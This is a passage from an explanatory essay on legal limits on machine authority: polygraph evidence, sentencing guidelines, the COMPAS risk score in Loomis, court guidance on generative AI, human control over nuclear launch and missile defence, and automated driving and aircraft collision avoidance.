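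Under the *Frye* test, judges rely on the relevant scientific experts to decide whether a technique is sound. Exclusion is meant to be temporary, since a technique becomes admissible once those experts accept it. In 1993 the US Supreme Court replaced the test in the federal courts with a standard that requires judges to assess for themselves whether expert evidence is relevant and reliable. Some federal appeals courts then dropped their blanket bans on polygraph evidence, but most states kept theirs.

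The Supreme Court considered polygraph evidence five years later. Edward Scheffer, an airman, had volunteered as an informant on drug investigations. In April 1992 he gave a urine sample and then took a polygraph test, and the examiner saw no deception when Scheffer denied using drugs. The urine contained methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer claimed to have taken the drug unknowingly and wanted to use the polygraph result to support that claim. A military rule of evidence prohibited any mention of polygraph tests, even when they helped the accused.

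In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials because nobody could establish how reliable the polygraph was. Some studies put the accuracy of the usual technique at about 87 per cent, while others put it close to chance. Even if the average had been known, a court could not tell whether the examiner was right about a particular person.

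Justice Clarence Thomas also wanted to rest the decision on the jury's role, which he said was to judge whether witnesses are truthful. He reasoned that a fingerprint expert gives jurors information they could not find themselves, while a polygraph examiner gives an opinion on the question they must decide, and that the examiner's "aura of infallibility" might lead them to stop judging for themselves. Only three other justices joined this part of his opinion. Justice Anthony Kennedy and the other three who upheld the rule thought the argument overreached and demeaned jurors, and they doubted that a total ban was wise. Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, pointed out that polygraph tests more often mistake honest people for liars than liars for honest people, so a passed test like Scheffer's deserves more trust than a failed one.

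A ban based on unreliability should end if the machine becomes reliable, but Thomas's argument would keep even a perfect lie detector out of court. His argument fell one vote short of a majority, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* still advises prosecutors to argue that the jury should judge credibility. Rulemakers have mostly followed the reliability argument. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published for comment a draft rule that would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence presented without an expert.

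### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Security agencies use the polygraph differently, to screen large numbers of people who are under no specific suspicion. The National Research Council illustrated the difficulty of such screening with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees that included 10 spies, and assumed a test more accurate than the evidence supported.

The agency can choose how suspicious a reading must be before someone fails. If it sets the threshold to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees also fail, so only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. A stricter threshold cuts the false alarms to 39 but catches only 2 spies. This stricter test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but the agency would be right about 99.9 per cent of them if it skipped the test and assumed everyone was loyal.

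The problem is mostly that spies are rare. If investigators applied the first threshold to 100 theft suspects, half of whom were lying, the same error rates would lead the test to flag about 40 liars and 8 honest people, so about five in six of those who failed would be lying. The council also thought the polygraph was almost certainly less accurate in screening than in questioning about a specific incident, because "Did you ever reveal classified information?" is vaguer than "Did you take the file home yesterday?"

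So courts exclude the polygraph even though it is most informative there, while agencies use it for screening, where it is least informative. This is partly defensible, because a wrong verdict can put someone in prison, whereas an agency can investigate further before it acts. The council therefore advised that agencies that do screen with the polygraph should treat failed tests "only as triggers for detailed follow-up investigation". This is a mild form of evidence limit, but following it takes a lot of work, since it means investigating 1,606 people to find 8 spies. The council accepted that the test may still deter spies and prompt confessions, though these benefits depend on people believing that it works.

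### Lie detectors at work

Congress had already limited lie detectors outside the courtroom. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (2008), a fact sheet on the statute, explains that most private employers may not ask employees or applicants to take a lie detector test, or use or ask about the results of one. The law goes further than courts that refuse to hear existing results, because it tries to prevent the test from being given.

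The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 has exemptions for security firms hiring guards, for companies that handle controlled drugs, and for employers investigating a loss who reasonably suspect an employee with access to the missing property. Even under these exemptions, employers may not dismiss or reject someone on the test result alone. The largest exemption is for federal, state and local governments, which the law does not cover.

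Less than seven months earlier, Congress had authorised the Defense Department to give lie detector tests to military staff, civilian staff and contractors with access to top secret information. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987) capped this programme at 5,000 examinations a year unless another law set a different number. The cap did not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency or certain other intelligence work. It limited how many people could be tested, but not how a failed test could affect an employee's career.

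The cap lasted 16 years. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2004* (2003) proposed removing it and extending testing to job applicants. Congress repealed the 1987 provision that November, the same year the National Research Council published its warning. The current law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, requires the department to obtain the person's consent, advise them of their right to consult a lawyer and ask only relevant questions, but sets no annual maximum.

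Congress also changed its position on polygraph testing at the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. In 1999 it made testing there mandatory and widened it to 13,000 people (Congressional Research Service, 2003). It later told the department to revamp the programme in light of the council's findings (Congressional Research Service, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, 2009). Legislators seem to have trusted the polygraph most when they were most worried about spies.

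More recent law also restricts software marketed as able to detect emotions such as anger, boredom or stress from a person's face or voice. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites limited reliability and differences in how people express emotions across cultures and situations, which is essentially the objection that eight justices accepted in *Scheffer*. It also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers, which better software would not solve. The Act still allows police and border authorities to use AI lie detectors where other law permits them, subject to its rules for high-risk systems.

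California followed on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883. From 1 January 2027, employers there may not use AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotional states or collect data from their nervous systems, according to *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026), which mainly covers SB 947, a companion law on automated discipline and dismissal. The ban exempts tools that ensure safety, which may weaken it, since an employer could present stress monitoring as accident prevention. Penalties reach only $500 per violation, and workers cannot sue, whereas the 1988 polygraph law lets them sue for reinstatement and lost wages.

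### Sentencing by table

A formula can have authority over a decision even when no computer is involved. Until the 1980s, American federal judges could usually choose any sentence up to a statutory maximum, and similar offenders received very different terms. Congress created a commission to write sentencing guidelines, which took effect in November 1987.

A judge applying the guidelines works out two numbers. The offence level, from 1 to 43, starts from a base for the crime and moves up or down with facts such as the quantity of drugs, the use of a gun or an early guilty plea. The criminal history category, from I to VI, reflects earlier sentences. The judge then looks up both in a table that gives a range in months. At level 20, the range is 33 to 41 months for someone with little or no record and 70 to 87 for someone in the highest category. Judges originally had to sentence within the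 range except in unusual cases. That rule came close to machine precedence, although a person still had to find the facts that determined the two numbers.

Those facts were the problem in *United States v. Booker* (2005). A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine with intent to distribute it, and the guidelines allowed at most 21 years and 10 months on the jury's findings. The judge then found it more likely than not that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. These findings raised the range to between 30 years and life, and the judge sentenced Booker to 30 years.

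Five Supreme Court justices held that this violated the right to a jury trial, because a judge's findings had raised the maximum. A different group of five, with only Ruth Bader Ginsburg in both, remedied the violation by striking out the provision that made the guidelines binding. Judges must still calculate and consider the range, but they may sentence outside it.

The constitutional objection in *Booker* was that a judge rather than a jury had found the facts, not that a formula had constrained human judgment. The four justices who dissented from the remedy would have kept the guidelines binding and had juries find those facts. Huq suggests in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that the same jury right could keep some algorithmic inputs out of sentencing, since if a judge may not displace the jury, a machine should not be allowed to either. This extension seems reasonable, but *Booker*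 did not decide it.

### The risk score in *Loomis*

COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, whereas the guidelines table is based on the current crime and the offender's record. COMPAS compares information from the offender's file and an interview with data on other people, then rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Northpointe treats the program's weighting of the factors as a trade secret.

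In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that the formula was secret and so he could not check it, that the judge had sentenced him as a member of a group, and that the score took account of his sex.

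In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all these arguments but restricted how judges may use the score. They may consider it when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, when assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, and when setting the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

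Any pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS score must carry written warnings to the judge that the method is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, and that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The report must also state that some studies had questioned the tool's treatment of minority offenders, and that its makers had designed it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

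The permitted and forbidden uses overlap. If a low score can keep an offender out of prison, a high score removes that chance, which is hard to distinguish from using the score to decide on imprisonment. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin similarly said in ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that he expected a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely.

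Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the limit by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Usually the only evidence of which a judge did is the judge's own account. Loomis's judge later said the sentence would have been the same without the score, and the higher court accepted this. The statement may well have been true, since the file listed twelve previous arrests, but nobody could test it, and a judge who had relied heavily on the score could sincerely say the same.

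A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argued that the warnings would do little. They tell judges to be sceptical but not how sceptical to be. The warning about minority offenders, for example, mentions "questions" but omits the ProPublica analysis behind them, which found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white ones. Northpointe disputed that finding. Judges also cannot inspect the formula, and they are prone to anchoring, in which a number pulls later judgments towards it even when it is weak evidence. The comment favoured excluding secret tools altogether, or restricting them until more studies existed. Even the Wisconsin justices had struggled to understand COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson said the court "needed all the help it could get" and complained that it had refused a brief from Northpointe.

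In the court's defence, judges without a score often rely on intuition, which comes with no warnings. The Wisconsin Supreme Court also noted that the state's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases. An expected rate of disagreement is probably a better safeguard than a written caution, because someone can check it. If judges almost never departed from a high score, the score would be determining their decisions, as SCHUFA's score did for German banks. But *Judging Risk* reports that judges vary widely in how they use risk assessments.

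### Judges and generative AI

China's Supreme People's Court set a broader limit in December 2022, when it issued an opinion on AI in the judicial system. Under the opinion, AI may not replace judges, however advanced it becomes. Its output may serve only as a reference, and judges must make the decisions and take responsibility for them. They may decline the software's help or stop using it at any time. The opinion reserves decisions for judges regardless of the software's error rate, and Thomas could not get a fifth vote for that kind of rule.

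However, the same opinion promotes AI in the courts, including software that finds similar cases, drafts documents and warns court managers when a judgment deviates from the usual pattern. A judge who expects such a warning may find it safer to follow the pattern, even though the decision is formally still the judge's.

Pasquale's *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) found no ruling from any court of last resort on whether the right to a fair procedure requires a human judge. Pasquale argued that it does, however well a machine performs, partly because people who judge others should themselves be subject to judgment, and a machine cannot experience prison or the loss of a benefit. Huq had concluded the opposite after considering accuracy, participation, the giving of reasons and effects on third parties, none of which he thought justified a general right to a human decision. He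 proposed instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would have courts consider how well the machine performs.

Courts that have addressed generative AI have agreed with Pasquale on who must decide. In 2023 a Colombian judge questioned ChatGPT and quoted its answers in a ruling on an autistic child's medical costs. Colombia's Constitutional Court let the ruling stand in August 2024 because the judge had reached the decision before consulting the program, but it held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, revised in 2025, makes them personally responsible for what they issue in their names. It accepts AI for tasks such as summarising text but advises against using it for legal research and analysis. Interim guidance for US federal courts, issued in July 2025, permits experiments with AI but cautions against delegating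 decisions on cases to it.

By 2026, the usual position was that judges may use AI to prepare but must decide personally. But much of judging happens in the preparation. In the summer of 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors. They later told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT on one and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on the other, and that the drafts had gone out without the usual review. Requiring someone to check every citation before the judge signs probably would have prevented the errors, while a rule about who decides would not have, since neither judge had handed a decision to a machine.

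## Nuclear launch: keeping the decision with people, 1960 to 2026

In nuclear command, roughly as in a modern court, machines prepare the information and a person makes the decision. But unlike a judge, who can adjourn, a president warned of incoming missiles may have less than ten minutes to decide whether to fire back, and nobody can reverse that decision. For most of the nuclear age, procedures and hardware upheld the principle that a person must make it, and there were hardly any written rules about machines.

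### From the sensor to the launch crew

In the American system, a retaliatory launch depends on a chain of people and machines:

| Link | What machines do | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Satellites sense the heat of rocket engines, and radars pick up the missiles some minutes later | Almost nothing at first |
| Assessment | Computers calculate the missiles' paths and likely targets | Officers at warning centres judge whether the attack is real |
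| Decision | Secure lines connect the president with military advisers | The president decides whether to launch and chooses among prepared options |
| Order | Networks carry a short coded message to the crews | Officers confirm the president's identity and send the message |
| Launch | The missile flies a preset course, and nobody can recall it | Two officers check the codes and turn their keys |

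*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated because they detect and track possible launches but rely on human operators to interpret the data.

A missile takes about half an hour to reach the United States from Russia, and perhaps half that from a submarine near the coast. The time pressure is worst under launch on warning, the option of firing land-based missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the first warheads can destroy them in their silos.

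Launch crews check that an order is genuine but do not judge whether it is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, while training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

### Two people and a coded lock

In December 1960 members of Congress's atomic energy committee toured NATO bases in Europe. They found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, in some places with a single American sentry to prevent their use. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the American weapons in Europe. These locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that its guards do not normally hold.

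The two-person rule dates from the same period. It forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and each of the two people must know enough to recognise a wrong move by the other. In a Minuteman launch centre, the key switches are too far apart for one officer to turn both.

Both measures make it harder for a stray signal to cause a launch, but their main purpose was to stop unauthorised people, such as a rogue officer, an ally or a thief. A coded lock would also open for a computer that had the code. Neither measure restrains the president, who can order a launch alone. The US Navy kept coded locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War because it feared that a crew might never receive the code. It instead required several officers to act together. The lock and the rule are therefore weak precedents for limiting machines, about as weak as the law on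 medical prescriptions.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters (NORAD) in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training tape that simulated such an attack had got into the live warning computers. Missile crews went on higher alert, and fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, none of which had detected a launch. The alarm lasted about six minutes. The Air Force later built a separate test site so that nobody would have to run simulations on the live system.

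Early on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But screens at the Pentagon showed different numbers, and the sensors had detected nothing. A 46-cent chip in a communications device had failed. To test the line, computers constantly sent messages formatted as attack reports, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. After the fault recurred three days later, engineers changed the test message and added the kind of error checks that commercial networks already used.

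Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had less evidence to judge by. He was in charge of the night shift at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from new early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computer reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and relations with Washington were very poor. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

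Stanislav Petrov later explained that he did not trust the new system and that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, but he admitted that he had not been certain. Ground radars showed nothing, though it was too early for them to confirm an attack. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rockets.

Petrov had no power to launch anything, though popular accounts sometimes say he refused to do so. His job was to assess the warning, and people far above him would have decided how to respond. Historians still disagree about how close the Soviet leadership would have come to firing if he had reported an attack.

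The American alarms ended because officers compared one machine's output with another's. A computer could make the same comparison, probably faster. Petrov's case is better evidence for human judgment, because he had no reliable independent reading and had to use what he knew about war and his equipment. But his reasoning was also risky, since an accidental or limited American launch might also have shown up as five missiles.

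### Clifford Johnson goes to court

Clifford Johnson, a computer specialist at Stanford University, thought that launch on warning had already given computers too much power. In lawsuits against the secretary of defence that began in 1984, he argued that the policy violated the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war. If the missiles had to be launched within minutes of a warning, Johnson reasoned, the president and the officers would only have time to follow a procedure that computers had started, and the computers would in effect have taken the country to war.

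Federal courts dismissed the suits on threshold grounds, which concern whether a court may hear a dispute, and no judge decided whether the constitutional argument was right. The federal appeals court for the western states upheld a dismissal in *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988).

Johnson's argument resembles the one that succeeded against SCHUFA, but there a court had found that lenders almost always followed the score. Johnson had no comparable evidence, because the procedures were secret and the government described launch on warning as an option that a president might decline. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 slightly weaken his argument, since the officers did depart from the script. But they had found contradictory data within minutes, and it is hard to know what they would have done without it.

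### Perimeter

The Soviet leadership also feared losing its missiles before it could use them, and in the 1980s it deployed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Bruce Blair, an American analyst and former missile launch officer, described it publicly in 1993. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on it, later explained how it operated.

In a crisis, the General Staff could switch Perimeter on. The system would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation, and check its communication link to the General Staff. If it detected explosions and the link was down, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country transmitting launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026)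 also describes a system that automatically delegated launch authority to a lower-level official.

Former Soviet insiders disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. Some told American interviewers after the Cold War that it could launch without any human action. Others, including Yarynich, said that the leadership had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. It is also unclear how much discretion the officers in the bunker had. They might have seen their task as a real decision, or as a last step that their orders required. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service, but its present design is secret.

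If Yarynich was right, Perimeter determined who could order a launch, but the decision to launch still belonged to a person. That was still considerable power, because a sensor fault combined with a communications failure could have given a few junior officers control of the arsenal. But Perimeter also gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait, since leaders who were confident of retaliation even after their own deaths had less need to launch at the first ambiguous warning. The partly automated system may therefore have made a hasty human decision less likely, provided the leaders trusted it.

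### The American law of 1987

The United States wrote its clearest rule on this subject for missile defence. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which began after a 1983 speech, was meant to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from orbit. The best time to hit a missile is the boost phase, while its engines are burning and before it releases its warheads and decoys. That leaves only four or five minutes, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), a paper in favour of the programme.

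Critics inferred that a computer would have to give the order to fire, and that a software error could therefore start a war. At a Senate hearing in 1984, officials did not rule out an automatic response, and Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision. Congress also asked its Office of Technology Assessment to analyse whether anyone could produce dependable software for such a system. In 1988 the office concluded that there was a significant probability of catastrophic failure the first time the system was used in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of performance.

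In December 1987, the U.S. Congress passed a defence authorisation act that restricted automated missile defence. Section 224 forbids federal agencies to plan, fund or otherwise support any command system for defence against ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase if that system could open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority".

This is a fairly strong approval rule. A person must affirmatively decide to fire, so giving an officer a few seconds to veto an attack that the computer will otherwise carry out is not enough. The ban also applies while engineers are still designing the system. However, it covers only the early part of a missile's flight, and it requires a human decision only to "initiate" fire, so one order could apparently start a battle in which computers then choose hundreds of targets.

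Congress also did not specify who must make the decision. An "appropriate level of authority" could mean the president, a general or the officer on shift. Since a president would be hard to reach and brief within four minutes, the decision would more likely fall to a junior officer or be approved in advance. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons has a similar gap in its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". In both cases, the word "appropriate" settled a disagreement about principle but left the department to decide what it required.

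Supporters of SDI said they already intended to do what the rule required. The Heritage Foundation reported that the Pentagon was designing the system so that a human commander would have to authorise fire and could shut it down. It added that an accident would do little damage, because interceptors launched towards the earth by mistake would burn up in the atmosphere. Such an accident would be less destructive than a mistaken nuclear launch, but an interceptor could also destroy a Russian rocket carrying a satellite or a cosmonaut, and in a crisis Moscow might well read the attack as the start of a war.

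The same paper praised Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors, each with its own computer and nearly complete autonomy once released. The Department of Defense's *1990 Report to Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1990) called the plan's introduction one of the programme's biggest breakthroughs. The Pentagon never deployed the interceptors, so nobody had to decide how much autonomy section 224 allowed.

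### Golden Dome

That question is open again. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new missile shield, now called Golden Dome, with interceptors in orbit. A law passed later that year provided $5.6 billion for space-based and boost-phase interception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome*.

Section 224 still appears to be law. An official compilation dated February 2025 includes it without any note of repeal. The U.S. Code summarises it in the past tense, as though it had expired, but does not list it as repealed, although it marks several neighbouring missile defence provisions as repealed in December 2024. The ban refers to "strategic defense" in general, so it did not end with SDI. In 2017 Congress told the Missile Defense Agency to develop a space-based layer capable of boost-phase defence, but that provision did not specify who would decide to fire.

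General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that its command system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and could move towards more automation as the threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, compare this to a slider and point out that he did not explain who moves it. On a strict reading of section 224, the government cannot legally even develop a boost-phase system with a fully automatic setting. On a looser reading, the officer who moves the slider makes the affirmative human decision the law requires. The wording supports either reading, and no court has chosen between them.

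Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and argue that nobody could approve each shot against hundreds of missiles. They want the government to write the rules in advance and rehearse them, as Israel does for its public warnings, which go out automatically within seconds of a radar detection. The comparison is useful but limited, because a mistaken shot cannot be taken back, whereas a false siren only sends people to a shelter for a few minutes. Gopalaswamy and Dant also searched the contracts awarded so far and found none that covered the rule connecting a sensor to a weapon.

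The constellation of interceptors did not yet exist in August 2026 (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, companies have finished designs and tested components and must next build prototypes, and the Pentagon will decide on production only after tests in space. Guetlein has said that he will drop space-based boost-phase interception if it is not affordable on a large scale (Aviation Week, *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*). Section 224 already matters, though, because it applies to planning and funding.

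Congress added another rule in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which the president signed on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Section 1654 makes the decision to engage in physical missile interception, including targeting and authorising a launch, an "inherently governmental function" that only federal officials and members of the armed forces may perform. A copy of PolicyRisk's *Prohibition on Privatized or Subscription-based Missile Defense Intercept Capabilities* updated in September 2026 shows that the rule is now part of the permanent military code.

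Read literally, the section reserves every engagement decision for a human, since a computer is neither an official nor a soldier. Congress probably did not intend this. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) explains that the section appears to rebuff SpaceX and other companies that wanted to own the shield and charge the Pentagon a subscription. A literal reading would also make it unlawful for Patriot batteries and Aegis ships to fire automatically at incoming ballistic missiles, and nothing suggests that Congress wanted to end that practice. Still, a rule against contractors taking the place of officials can end up covering machines too, and a court that read the section literally could turn it into a broader limit on machines than section 224.

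### Promises since 2022

Governments began to make explicit promises about AI and nuclear launch in 2022. Britain said in June that it would keep human political control of its nuclear weapons. That summer the United States, Britain and France jointly told the parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States repeated the commitment in its nuclear policy review that October. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such joint statement by the United States and China.

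The 2022 promise is much broader than the one in Lima because the word "informing" covers warning and advice as well as the order itself. In 2024, *Statement of Policy with Respect to Nuclear Weapons*, an amendment from Markey, Sanders and colleagues, would have put nearly the same words into the annual defence act, but the Senate did not take it up.

Congress adopted a narrower text that December. Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, states that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The section states a policy but does not ban anything, cut off funding or create an offence, and it protects only the execution of a decision. It also presents AI as useful for strengthening early-warning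 networks and making planning more efficient, provided that the military takes care.

None of these texts binds a government that changes its mind. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow a machine that launches on its own but have made no formal commitments to renounce one. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an obvious place for such a commitment, ended in May without consensus on an outcome document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February with no successor.

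### The case for more automation

Those who want machines to do more usually argue that an attack may leave only minutes to respond, so a human decision could come too late. This argument is strong for interceptors that must hit a missile during its short boost phase, because they can miss their chance while an officer decides. It is weaker for nuclear retaliation, because submarines at sea would survive a first strike and a president who waits can still respond. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) therefore recommends that the major powers move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give people more time to decide instead of giving the decision to a computer.

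Waiting does not help if the attack kills everyone who could give the order. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand for this reason. But a government can arrange retaliation through people. Each British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who are to open them only if an attack has destroyed the government at home. The prime minister decides in advance without knowing the circumstances, much as the owner of a spring gun does, but a commander still has to read the letter and act on it.

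The most troubling argument for automation is that it makes threats more believable. When two countries can destroy each other, a threat by either to use nuclear weapons first is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. A machine that will fire regardless removes this doubt. Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on British members of parliament and the public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down.

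Survey answers are only a rough guide to what a cabinet would do. An opponent also cannot inspect the software and would have to take Moscow's word that nobody could switch it off. If the threat did work, it would work only because no human could intervene, which would also make a false alarm fatal. Schwartz and Horowitz present their result as a warning about what states may be tempted to do. It also suggests that a government gives up some leverage by promising to keep humans in control, which is a reason to doubt that it would keep an informal promise in a serious crisis.

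### Warning and advice

Each of the three false alarms ended at the assessment stage, before any president or general secretary had to decide whether to launch. A promise that covers only the final decision would allow a government to automate the assessment completely. The president would still give the order, but based on a warning that no person had questioned.

Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, told a Washington audience that AI could speed up decisions and shape what commanders believe to be true without having authority over a weapon (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026). He thinks these effects may pose the greatest risks. The Arms Control Association adds that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a list of options that leaves out the more creative ones. It calls the principle of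 a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, since governments have not agreed what it means or how to enforce it.

Automating more of the assessment could also prevent errors. Agahi describes software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks, and methods for detecting faulty sensors. Such fault detection might have caught the failed chip in 1980 before any bomber crew started its engines. But Agahi is concerned that software may detect a launch correctly and still fail to account for the political and military situation that determines whether it is a threat.

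Much therefore depends on how the military builds the software. The American officers of 1979 and 1980 could check their screens against separate satellite and radar readings, and Petrov knew the weaknesses of the one system he had. If a program merges all the sensors into a single assessment and shows it as highly certain, an officer may have nothing to check it against. A rule could require warning centres to keep the separate readings available and train officers to use them, but none of the promises made since 2022 is that specific.

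## Trains, aircraft and cars: who prevails, the operator or the machine, 1968 to 2026

The pilots of two aircraft on a collision course have even less time to act than a president warned of a nuclear attack, sometimes only half a minute. Some transport regulations require a person to stay in control of the vehicle, while others let the machine prevail for a few seconds or drive the whole way.

### A driver for every vehicle

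The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), agreed in Vienna to make traffic rules more uniform across borders, required every moving vehicle to have a driver and every driver to "at all times be able to control his vehicle". The sentence about control also covers people guiding animals, so the drafters were probably thinking of drunk or careless drivers. The convention is therefore weak evidence of a deliberate limit on machines.

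The sentence caused no problems until cars began to brake and steer by themselves. OICA's *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013), a proposal from the carmakers' international association, addressed doubts about whether driver assistance systems were compatible with it. If a car brakes before the driver notices the danger, it is hard to say that the driver was in control.

An amendment that took effect in 2016 resolved the doubt. According to CLEPA's *Vienna Conventions from 1968 are still at the core of automated driving*, it let a vehicle take over driving tasks if its technology met United Nations vehicle regulations or if the driver could override it or switch it off. The amendment therefore did not also require the driver to be able to override a system that met the regulations, but the car still needed a driver.

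Eight governments, including those of France, Sweden and Russia, proposed a new article in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020). The article, in force since July 2022, keeps the requirement that every vehicle have a driver, but the requirement is "deemed to be satisfied" while an automated driving system is in use. The system must comply with national technical rules and national law on its operation. It must also carry out all the "real-time operational and tactical functions" of driving, such as steering, watching the road and planning manoeuvres. These do not include choosing the destination, so that decision stays with the passenger.

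The article applies only in countries that allow such systems, so no government has to accept driverless cars just because its neighbour does. A car that lawfully drives itself in one country may need a human driver once it crosses the border.

The driver rule lasted more than half a century, but for most of that time no carmaker could have broken it. Once it began to block a product that manufacturers wanted to sell, governments worked around it in about a decade. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The requirement is now largely about the quality of the driving, since UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that these systems must perform at least as well as a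 competent human driver.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, most of them children. A Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed near the German town of Überlingen.

Each aircraft had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. TCAS first warns the crew that another aircraft is close. If a collision still looks likely, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate by radio, so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

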